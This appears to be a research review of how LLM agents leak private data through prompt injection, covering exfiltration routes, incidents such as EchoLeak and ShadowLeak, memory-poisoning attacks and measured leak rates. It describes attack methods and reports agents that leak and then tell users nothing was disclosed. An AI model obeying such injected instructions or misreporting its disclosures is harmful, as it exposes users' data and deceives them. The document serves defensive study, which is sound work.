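At least one protected value appeared in the tool-call arguments in 60 of the 120 sessions. When a model leaked anything, it usually leaked most of the profile, copying an average of 3.25 of the four fields. Stricter written policies reduced the number of leaks:

| Policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak | Rate |
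|--|--|--|
| No privacy rule | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four fields unless authorized | 14 of 30 | 46.7% |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, and ranked above any conflicting document | 8 of 30 | 26.7% |

In the first row, the models had not seen the rule they broke, so those 20 leaks show a tendency to overshare rather than disobedience. In the other three rows, the models were given a rule and still leaked in 40 of 90 sessions.

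The models in this average also differed widely. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models did not leak in any of their 12 sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions with no policy and in four of six under the strictest one. A developer who tested a policy on one model could not assume it would work on another.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall leak rate, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but its true rate was probably higher. The researchers looked for leaks only in tool-call arguments, and in ten of the model's sessions they could not recover any arguments from its output.

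Someone reading only the models' accompanying text would have missed many of the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using any of the phrases that the researchers had chosen as signs that a model was knowingly making an exception to the policy. Users who see only the agent's final reply would have even less evidence of a leak.

The study is small and covers only one task. Each model faced each combination of pressure and policy once, so one session changes a model's leak rate under one policy by almost 17 percentage points. The researchers sent no data out, so the results measure disclosure, not exfiltration. They also put the policy, the profile and the attacker's document into one labelled prompt. In a working agent, the document would normally arrive as a tool result, and models are trained to give tool results less weight than their instructions. Leak rates might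 be lower there, though the benchmark results on tool-result injections give no reason to expect them to reach zero.

### Leaks that copy nothing

An agent can reveal a fact without stating it. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) distinguishes explicit leakage, where a reply contains the protected value, from implicit leakage, where a reader can infer it with high confidence from the conversation. For example, if an agent mentions a prescription for sertraline and regular psychotherapy, the reader can guess that the patient has depression.

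In one scenario, an agent answers questions about a patient so that an insurer can approve a heart-treatment claim. The agent may share the patient's current diagnoses but not the family's medical history. The researchers had a second AI ask the questions and adapt them to each answer. Across their tests, the second AI obtained the protected information in up to 75% of conversations, and a leak was most likely after 10 to 20 exchanges. The models tested are now old, but the result shows why a test with a single question can miss a leak.

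The condition used by Dong and colleagues covers derived values as well as copies, but derived values are much harder to detect. They tested whether a customer's income influenced the rest of a tool call when the model did not copy it. In 60 calls to the DeepSeek models, they varied only the income. The models worded their output differently each time, so every pair of calls with the same income differed somewhere, as did almost every pair with different incomes. These differences are therefore not evidence of a leak. The product tier, where income was most likely to show, was "standard" in all 60 calls.

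To check that the test could have found an effect, the researchers then allowed the models to choose a tier by income, and the models did so correctly in all 30 calls. The models could therefore use income this way but apparently did not when the policy forbade it. The researchers tested only two models and one kind of inference, and did not examine what a patient questioner could piece together over a long conversation.

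### An assistant that kept its system prompt

In November 2026 the security company Quarkslab described a test it had carried out for a customer. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports more than two hundred attempts to extract information from the customer's support assistant, which was not yet public. The first 129 failed, and the assistant never disclosed its system prompt.

It did disclose much of the rest of its context and internal workings:

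- the structure of the system, including the agents it was made of
- its tool calls, with the arguments
- internal procedures written for support staff
- the output of the classifier that screened messages for safety

This assistant would have passed a test that checked only whether it leaked a secret planted in the system prompt. The assistant's main protection was an instruction in that prompt, and El Yadini argues that such an instruction makes the model judge the question without checking the answer's contents.

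Protecting the system prompt therefore does not protect the rest of the context. If the health insurer moved its threshold for paying disputed claims from the system prompt to a searchable staff document, the agent would still read the threshold whenever it looked up the procedure, and could then disclose it. The agent could also disclose the diagnosis, which has to be in the context for the agent to do its job.

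The finding comes from one assistant, and Quarkslab does not know which model it used. To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the problem on an imitation health insurer, so the article can't show how common such leaks are.

### When a disclosure counts as a leak

Some of what an assistant reads is supposed to reach the user. For example, support staff write procedures so that customers get correct answers, and an answer based on a procedure reveals part of it. A definition of a leak has to exclude this kind of intended disclosure.

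The strictest definition in computer security is noninterference, which here would require that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's private data. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that this is too strict for a useful agent. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free, and one of the people asking may be an attacker. Security researchers usually handle such cases by declassification, which means writing a policy that lists what the system may release. The "allow" rule of Dong and colleagues is one such policy. Dongol objects that somebody has to write a new policy for each task.

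Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and the same security checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. In simplified form, for any two possible values d₁ and d₂ of the user's data:

if an attacker can tell d₁ from d₂ by attacking the agent, then an attacker can also tell d₁ from d₂ by sending content to the reference agent.

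In an example called Meeting Reply, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an email that contains an injection instead of a meeting request, and the agent obeys it and sends the calendar. Alice did not authorize this, but it is not a leak by Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting.

In the second example, Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and the injection makes it add the code to its reply. No email would make the reference agent do that, so this is a leak. The agent obeyed an injection in both examples, so counting successful injections would not distinguish them.

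Dongol's relative security covers only what an injection adds, while the condition in *The Claws in Plain Sight* covers any flow that isn't permitted, whoever caused it, so the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the insurer had designed its agent to include the diagnosis in every request to the survey company. The reference agent would do the same, so there would be no leak under relative security. Dong and colleagues would count each request as a violation if the privacy policy forbade it.

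Dongol's definition also applies to fewer systems. The agent must fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted, since otherwise the reference agent has no plan to follow. The insurer's agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, so the definition does not strictly cover it. The definition does not cover the Quarkslab case either, because Dongol assumes the user's request is trusted, and the user was the attacker in that case.

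Even where the definition applies, whether information leaks can depend on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, which allows the agent to send one message with that text. An injection tells the agent to send a private value first. The security check blocks this unless the private value is identical to the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who can see the message and time it learns whether the private value matches the reply, but one who sees only the message learns nothing, because its text is the same either way.

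## How disclosed data leaves the system

An attacker who hides an injection in the clinic's invoice needs a route by which the member's diagnosis can leave the insurer's system. Microsoft (2025), explaining how it defends its own products, lists images, clickable links, tool calls and covert channels, in which the attacker learns something just from whether the agent acts. Adding the plain reply, and separating web requests from other tool calls, gives five routes:

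| What carries the data | Who can observe it | Main control |
|--|--|--|
| The visible reply | The user, and anyone else who can read the conversation | A filter that checks the reply before the software displays it |
| A web request by the agent | The site that receives it, and the company running the agent if it keeps logs | Limits on which addresses the agent may open |
| An image or link in the reply | The site that hosts the image or the linked page | Software that refuses to load outside images or show outside links |
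| A message or file sent by a tool | The recipient, and whoever runs the tool | User approval of the content and the recipient |
| The pattern of the agent's actions | The site on which the agent acts | Choosing options that reveal nothing, or choosing where the site can't see |

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. Removing it still takes work, because one agent may have all five routes, and a control on one often leaves the others open.

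### The visible reply

The insurer can defend against a direct injection by filtering the model's replies for the API key before they reach the member, as the test software in NEVAN did for the planted code.

Such a filter can recognise a fixed string that it has been given, but it would probably miss an implicit leak, such as a drug name that points to a diagnosis. An attacker who used an indirect injection can benefit from the reply only if they can also read the conversation, for instance in a shared chat channel.

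### Web requests behind a harmless answer

An agent can leak data just by loading a web page, because it sends the page's address to the site that hosts it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that an address can contain private information and that websites commonly log the addresses people request.

The user may have no way to notice the leak. A tool call and the final reply are separate outputs, and many products show only the reply. An agent asked to summarise an article can send the user's data in a request and then write a good summary, so checking the summary won't reveal the leak.

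In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often this happens in a laboratory setting. They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put made-up sensitive data in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page, including its title and description, so an injection could enter the context without the user seeing it. A separate server acted as the attacker's server and recorded every request it received, so the study measured exfiltration as well as disclosure.

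The researchers tried four positions for the injection, two ways of reaching the page, and both simple and complicated injected instructions. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply gave no sign of the attack. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

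The 88% includes requests that may not have contained the secret. With simple instructions, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. With complicated instructions, it did so in 26.3%, although later requests may have contained more.

Lan and colleagues then took one of the simple attacks, which had always worked, and ran it 30 times against each of several defences:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
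|--|--|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content, labelling it untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and markers together | 56.7% |
| List of permitted sites | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% |

The list of permitted sites gave the clearest result, because the agent tried to send data in all 30 runs and the software blocked every attempt. The control works outside the model, so it can block the data even when the model follows the injected instructions. The test was easy, though, because the researchers deliberately used an attacker's address that was not on the list.

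The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter that inspects finished requests should not affect how often the model tries to send one, but attempts fell from 100% of runs to 23.3% with the word filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the data in a form the word filter did not recognise. If it had, some requests should have got through, but none did.

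The researchers acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker, because the agent had almost no instructions of its own and the secret was in plain view. They suspect that larger models could be even more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more closely. Results on the tool-result benchmark by McCauley and colleagues are mixed. Qwen 3 235B, a much larger relative of the model in *Silent Egress*, did badly, while Claude Opus 4.6 did well. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current flagship model would leak data. The finding that an agent's reply can look normal even when it has leaked data does not depend on the model's size.

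### Who can see the request

An employer can't catch such requests by monitoring its own network if the agent runs on somebody else's computers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks. If a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, a single email from an attacker could make it leak data from the inbox. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so monitoring the user's computer or the employer's network could not detect it.

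Radware, a security company, reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix.

OpenAI has since described a control on its own side that checks the exact address before the agent opens it. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public. If an address is in that record, it is unlikely to contain anything from the user's conversation, and the agent may open it automatically. If not, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because such sites can forward a request elsewhere and partly because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through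 them.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that most of the attacks the company knows of fail because the model refuses. When the model does not refuse, ChatGPT is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Neither post gives a success rate for these checks. The second mentions a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing, so refusals alone were not enough.

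Anthropic uses a similar rule for Claude, whose web tool may open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rule, which was that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul used the gap to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed it by removing the tool's ability to follow those links.

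### Images and links in a reply

Chat software often displays images inside the model's replies. To show an image, the user's browser requests it from the site that hosts it, and that request can carry data in the same way as a request from the agent. The browser sends the request as soon as the reply appears. The user may see an image or a broken-image icon.

This route has been public knowledge for years. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says its author reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI showed little interest at the time. In May 2023, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that browsers would generally refuse to load images in its replies. It did this with a content security policy, a standard browser feature that restricts where a page may load material from.

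A clickable link sends data out only when the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The flaw exposed information from a user's inbox, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. The paper also reports that Amazon addressed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

Some messaging apps remove the need for a click by fetching a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that this sends the same kind of request as clicking. Software that posts to Slack can turn these previews off for its own messages (Willison, 2024).

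#### EchoLeak

The best-known case of an image carrying data out is EchoLeak, which the security startup Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot could read the victim's emails and every file the victim had access to. An attacker only had to send an email and didn't need an account at the victim's company.

Reports call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an employee who occasionally asks Copilot questions as part of normal work. If Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering, it could put internal data into the reply, and the software sent the data out when it loaded an image. The attack got past Microsoft's existing injection detector, filter for outside links and restriction on images.

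Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on June 11 and said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who thought five months was very long for such a repair. Gruss said it took that long partly because the problem was new and Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

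Other companies have had to close the same route. According to Willison, an injection in one email could make the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send out the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Salesforce's Agentforce exposed the email addresses of sales contacts because its security policy still trusted an expired web domain. Salesforce corrected the policy and also restricted the links its agent can produce.

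In June 2026 The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, another Copilot vulnerability, which could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft has fixed it, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (December 5, 2026), Fadilpašić reported three more methods, together called ReLeak, that put users' data at risk.

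### Messages and files sent by tools

An agent that can send email or upload files can be made to send data to an attacker directly, without an image or specially written address. The company that runs a tool also receives everything the agent writes in the tool's input fields, and *ContextLeak* (2026) examines the case in which that company is the attacker. In the first half of 2026, Willison noted reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, two agents for office work, had exposed users' files.

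The usual control is to ask the user for approval. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email but leaves the user to approve and send it. The insurer could have its agent do the same, and a member would probably notice a diagnosis in an email to a stranger.

Approval works less well for an agent that takes dozens of steps. Lan and colleagues argue that asking users to approve every network request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that users often can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate. Approval also helps little if the screen shows the tool's name but not the text the agent is about to send.

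### What an agent's choices reveal

Suppose the member asks the insurer's agent to find a physiotherapist on an outside website. The site has a general search and a separate page for spinal injuries. If the agent opens that page, this reveals something about the diagnosis to the site, even though the agent has not typed the diagnosis.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents give facts away like this. The test involves no injection. An agent first completes a task on one website, where it learns a private fact about the user, such as trade union membership. It then does another task on a second website, such as registering for a community event. The second site offers one option for each possible value of the fact, including registration through the union, and a general option that works just as well. The user has told the agent not to tell any website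 about their other accounts or personal details. The researchers count a leak if the agent picks the option that matches the fact.

An agent might pick the union option for some other reason, so the researchers also ran sessions in which the agent had not visited the first site. Their leakage score is the difference, in percentage points:

LS = 100 × (p_loaded − p_cold)

Here p_loaded is the share of sessions in which an agent that knows the fact picks the matching option, and p_cold is the same share for an agent that doesn't know it. If the shares were 70% and 5%, the score would be 65. The researchers rotated the fact through its possible values and shuffled the options so that a preference for one name or position would not be counted as a leak.

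The benchmark has 20 kinds of private fact and 100 tasks. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents that knew the fact picked the matching option 61.1% of the time. They picked any given non-matching option only 1.2% of the time, so a single visit could reveal a good deal to the website's operator. Average leakage scores ranged from 53.4 for Qwen3-VL 235B to 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

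The scores depended much more on the kind of fact than on the model:

| Kind of fact | Leakage score |
|--|--|
| Personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as a document the user owns | 72.8 to 95.6 |
| Sensitive affiliations, reading interests and sources of credit | 53.6 to 57.5 |
| Which bank, health provider or other service the user has an account with | 2.6 to 13.9 |

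The low scores in the last row show that agents can withhold a fact. When a site offered to import health records from a named provider, the agents entered the details manually in 88.1% of sessions. They seem to treat naming a provider as disclosing that the user has an account there, but they don't seem to treat opening the help page for one subscription plan as disclosing which plan the user has.

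In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its own notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still leaked it in 56.7% of them. In 34.5% of all leaking sessions, the agent's final reply assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. In one of these, Claude opened the guide to the user's subscription plan and explained that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". This looks more like a narrow idea of what counts as disclosure than an attempt to deceive, but it still misinforms the user.

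Agents leaked more when the first task required the fact, with an average score of 70.7, compared with 32.0 for tasks they could complete without it. The difference seems to come from what they wrote in their notes. They recorded the fact in 93.3% of sessions when they needed it and in 25.5% when they didn't, but once it was in the notes, they leaked it at similar rates. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend that agents carry over only what the next task needs and prefer a general option when one is available.

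These results differ from the small test by Dong and colleagues, in which a customer's income did not affect the product tier an agent chose. This may be because *AgentTell* offers a choice that names the private fact, which makes the matching option look like the helpful one. Real websites often do the same, with separate pages for each profession or plan, but the benchmark's sites were simple and artificial. Its agents also kept their full history between tasks, and agents that summarise or clear their context may leak less.

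A website can also deliberately use an agent's choices to learn about its user. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* with four agents and three models, using 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of longer conversations. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the attacker misses true information or adds false information. Using only the agents' visits, they achieved an average F1 of 0.89 for recovering the concepts in users' questions and 0.80 for recovering users' profiles.

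Four existing defences changed these scores by less than 0.03, since a check on outgoing content finds no private content to block. Liang and colleagues built a defence that hides the agent's choices from the website. The software downloads a set amount of material regardless of the user's private context, and the agent then selects what it needs from the local copy. This cut both scores to 0.39, so the attacker still learned something.

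## How one injection can reach past and future conversations

Most of the leaks described so far involved information from a single session. An assistant with memory can also read information from earlier sessions, so one injection may expose things the user typed months ago. An injection can also make the assistant save text to its memory, where it may affect future sessions.

### Two designs for memory

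Some assistants add a summary of what they have stored about the user to the context of every session. Others have a tool for searching old conversations, and the model decides when to use it.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes a loaded summary in detail. In spring 2025 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, questioned ChatGPT about its own system prompt. He found that it contained:

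- memories the user had saved, with dates
- notes on how the user liked answers to look
- notes on topics from conversations as far back as 2023
- facts about the user, such as name, profession and city
- everything the user had typed in about 40 recent conversations, without ChatGPT's replies
- account and device details, such as the subscription plan, country and browser

Rehberger relied on the model's own description, which was not always accurate. ChatGPT once listed three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. But two accounts gave similar results, and he could compare the listed messages with what he had typed.

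Those messages are probably the most sensitive item. A summary might record that a user asked about back pain, while the messages would include any medical report the user had pasted in. Older conversations were less exposed. Rehberger asked three times about specific topics from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about them.

The design has since changed. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that ChatGPT continually updates. ChatGPT can also search past chats, the user's stored files and connected apps such as Gmail for context when this seems likely to improve a response. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

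Claude has both a search tool and a stored memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the search tool is available on paid plans. It covers all of a user's chats outside projects, which are separate workspaces. Inside a project, it covers only that project's chats. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Willison prefers this to ChatGPT's preloaded profile because users can see when Claude looks at their old conversations.

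Claude's memory used to be a summary that the software rewrote every 24 hours and loaded into every new conversation outside projects. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved most users to a set of topics that Claude saves and updates during conversations. This memory is on by default for individual accounts.

### What each design exposes

In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the stored information p that enters the context comes from everything the system keeps, P:

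p = Access(P)

With a loaded summary, p is in the context before the user types anything. An injection only has to make the model repeat it, but can't extract more than the summary contains. With a search tool, the model can fetch more of P during the session, so an injection could make it retrieve a conversation unrelated to the user's task. This requires an extra tool call, which the user may notice or the software may block.

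Suppose the health insurer gives its agent both kinds of memory. In March, a member tells the agent about her depression while disputing a claim. In July, she asks about a dental bill, and the dentist's invoice contains an injection. The injection can reach the depression at once if the summary mentions it, and can otherwise still make the agent search for the March conversation.

Anthropic's privacy settings show the same difference between memory and chat search. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics to its memory. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks. These limits apply to memory, so the search tool may still find an ordinary chat in which the user discussed a diagnosis. A user can keep a chat out of both memory and search by opening it in incognito mode.

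Deleting a conversation may not remove everything derived from it. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, and Anthropic warns that Claude's memory entries can too. A user who regrets telling an assistant something may have to delete both the chat and the memory.

### The Memory Heist

In *The Memory Heist* (2026), developer Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could take personal details from Claude's memory. He tested the ordinary chat assistant on his own account, without connected apps, code execution or experimental settings. At the time, Claude loaded a daily summary into every conversation and could also search the user's full history.

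Paul considered the memory system itself secure, but combining it with web browsing created the danger. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes this as a case of the lethal trifecta. Memory supplied the first element, private data. The web tool supplied the other two, since it could read hostile text and send data out in the addresses it opened.

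Anthropic had anticipated the simplest version of this attack. When Paul asked Claude to open an address containing his name, the web tool blocked the request because he had not typed that exact address and no search had returned it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so an attacker who ran a website could influence which addresses were available to Claude by choosing the site's links.

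Claude treated several of Paul's injections as suspicious before one worked, and he gives no success rate. Once Claude had opened his website, the successful attack obtained his full name, home town and employer. The conversation looked normal to the user throughout.

Even these three facts could help an attacker, because a home town is a common answer to the security questions companies use to check a customer's identity. A summary would typically hold all three, so the attack may not have needed the search tool. Paul's demonstration is therefore better evidence of a risk from loaded summaries than of a risk that whole conversations will leak.

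Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem itself and did not pay him a reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following such links, which somewhat limited Claude's ability to browse from one page to another. The fix does not change what Claude can read from memory, so an injection that sent data out another way could expose the same details.

### Four other demonstrations

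Researchers have reported similar attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Embrace The Red described attacks on ChatGPT in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (August 2025) and on Claude in *Claude Pirate* (October 2025). Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, described flaws in Claude that the security company Oasis had found. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) covers Grok, xAI's assistant.

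| Demonstration | What the attacker could reach | What the user did | Status |
|--|--|--|--|
| ChatGPT, August 2025 (Embrace The Red) | Messages from recent conversations, saved memories and profile notes | Asked ChatGPT to process a web page or PDF | OpenAI blocked it around August 2025 |
| Claude, October 2025 (Embrace The Red) | The user's last conversation, through a feature that can search all past chats | Asked Claude to summarise a document | Anthropic accepted that such reports are in scope; no fix reported |
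| Claude, March 2026 (Luz) | Past conversations and memory | Opened a link that filled in Claude's message box, then pressed Enter | Anthropic fixed the injection and was still working on the other flaws |
| Grok, August 2026 (Adversa AI) | Name, approximate location, subscription level and the user's messages in the current conversation | Asked Grok to summarise a web page | Still worked on August 19 |

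The Grok attack reached less history than the others. Adversa's article describes the theft of messages only from the conversation where the attack took place, although its headline refers to stolen "chat histories". These messages can still be private, and the demonstration used a health summary. Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August.

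Claudy Day shows how much more an attacker can do with access to past conversations. Luz writes that an injection could have Claude build a profile of the user from old chats, look for a particular subject such as a merger or a medical concern, or decide what was sensitive. With the last option, the attacker would not need to know anything about the victim. All of this was possible in a default Claude session with no outside services connected.

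That attack also falls between direct and indirect injection. The attacker wrote the hidden instructions, but the user submitted them along with the visible text in the message box, so they reached Claude as part of the user's message, with more authority than text on a web page would have. Training a model to distrust tool results would not help much here, because the software labelled the attacker's text as the user's.

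None of the four attacks required the user to do anything obviously reckless. In three of them, the user only asked the assistant to read or summarise something, which is among the most common uses of such products. Luz recommends teaching people that links and pre-filled prompts can contain hidden instructions. Such training might have helped against Claudy Day, but it does little to protect someone who just wants a summary.

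### How the companies responded

Companies have not always treated such leaks as security flaws. Rehberger reported his October 2025 finding to Anthropic, which closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. Five days later, Anthropic said that such data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

Rehberger had waited much longer for OpenAI. In October 2024 he reported the weakness behind the ChatGPT attack, and it was still open when he prepared his demonstration the following year. He asked about a fix several times in the month before he published but received no update. Embrace The Red later reported that measures OpenAI added around August 2025 had stopped the attack, although small amounts of information might still leak. Like Anthropic's response to Paul, these measures restrict how data can leave but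 don't stop injections.

Another approach is to keep the user's memories away from the model that reads untrusted pages. *HackedGPT* (2025), by the security company Tenable, reports that ChatGPT passed some browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which could not see those memories. An injection on a web page could still influence SearchGPT, but SearchGPT had no personal history to disclose. The report says this should protect the user "theoretically". The protection would fail if SearchGPT passed the attacker's instructions back to the main model, which can see the memories, and the main model followed them.

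### When injected text survives the session

An injection can also affect future conversations through an agent's memory. In 2024, Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* showed that an injection could save instructions in ChatGPT's memory and make it leak later conversations too. Rehberger had reported in May that an injection could plant false memories, and OpenAI had closed that report as a safety issue. He demonstrated continuing data theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September.

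Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack on ChatGPT that exposed the user's chat history, memories, and data from connected services such as Gmail and GitHub. Radware also demonstrated a persistent version that could leak all of the user's future conversations with ChatGPT.

In June 2026 Xie and colleagues gave this kind of attack a general model and called it cross-session stored prompt injection. They compare it to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website and the code runs when someone else opens the page. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

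π ⇝ m, with m ∈ Pₛ₊₁

Here π is the attacker's text in session s, m is what the system stores as a result, and Pₛ₊₁ is the stored state available in the next session. The arrow means the system produced m from π during normal operation, so the attacker does not need direct access to the store. m may be a summary or paraphrase of π.

For the attack to succeed, the software must bring the stored text m into the context in a later session, and m must then change what the model says or does in the way the attacker wanted. The attacker doesn't need to be present during that session or know what the user will ask.

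Besides a memory feature, the state P includes any workspace files, databases and connected-tool data that later sessions can read. For example, if the insurer's agent copied an injection from an invoice into a case note, the agent could read the injection again whenever it opened that case.

### How often stored injections work

Xie and colleagues tested this with 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. They used five models to run an agent with memory, a file system and 14 tools. The agent received the attacker's request in one session and could save information from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the stored state and started a new session with a harmless request from the victim. They ran every case three times.

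They measured success at each stage:

| Stage | Average success |
|--|--|
| The agent stores something from the attacker's request | 77.4% |
| The stored information enters the later session's context, if the agent stored it | 86.3% |
| It has the effect the attacker wanted, if it enters the context | 64.6% |
| The whole attack | 41.9% |

The overall rate is the product of the three stage rates for any one set of cases:

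N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

N is the number of attempts, N_W is the number in which the agent stored something, N_I is the number in which the stored content then entered the context, and N_A is the number that achieved the attacker's aim. The averages in the table do not multiply to exactly 41.9% because the study averaged each rate separately over models and settings.

Models with similar overall rates could fail at different points. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the attacker's information in 37.0% of attempts but acted on it whenever it was retrieved. Llama 3.1 8B stored it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it was retrieved. GLM-5.1 would benefit most from better checks on what it reads back, and Llama 3.1 8B from stricter rules on what it saves.

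Stored information always came back if the software loaded it by default, but only about half the time if the agent had to retrieve it. Most failures occurred because the agent never ran a search. Loading a summary by default therefore gives a planted entry more chances to affect future conversations, though it limits how much of past conversations an injection can read.

The attacker's aim affected success even more. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences, such as those between products, only 6.8%. A model often has no basis for rejecting a stored fact, but it may already have criteria for making a choice. In just over half of the cases where the planted information returned but had no effect, the agent had kept its original criteria.

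Xie and colleagues tested four open-source detectors, which caught few of the attacks. The best one flagged 14.8% of them when the injected text first arrived and 36.2% when it came back. The other three did much worse. The researchers attribute the low rates to the way all four tools judge each interaction separately, since the text may look harmless until a later task gives it an effect.

The tests behind the 41.9% figure measured false facts, altered preferences and changed actions, not leaked conversations. The attacker's text reached the agent as a request, so results could differ for text hidden in a document. The models tested included GPT-5 mini and the older Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

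### Stored injections in real products

There is some evidence that a large commercial model can fail in the same way. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports ten trials in April 2026 in which Rehberger asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image containing false information about the user. In five of them, Claude saved false details to its memory, including an invented name, age and job, which it would then have used in later conversations.

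In every trial, Claude noticed a possible injection or questioned whether it should save the information, but this was not enough to stop the attack. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as a safety issue and suggested that he send the research to another address, from which he received no answer.

Planting an instruction seems to be harder than planting a fact. Claude's system prompt prohibited storing passwords or word-for-word commands, and Rehberger found that reasoning models such as Opus were more resistant to lasting instructions. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that planting false facts succeeded about twice as often as changing the agent's actions. Rehberger's result therefore does not show that Claude would leak later conversations, which ChatGPT did in 2024.

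Software can give a memory too much authority by where it places it in the context. Cisco found that an attacker could alter Claude Code's stored memory so that the agent recommended insecure programming practices as good ones. The agent read these memories as part of its system prompt, the part of the context that models are trained to trust most. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says greatly reduced the problem.

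### Whether anyone has stolen conversations this way

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and none of the reports documents a theft from a real user. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim might see only a normal summary of a web page, and outside researchers can't search the companies' logs for thefts.

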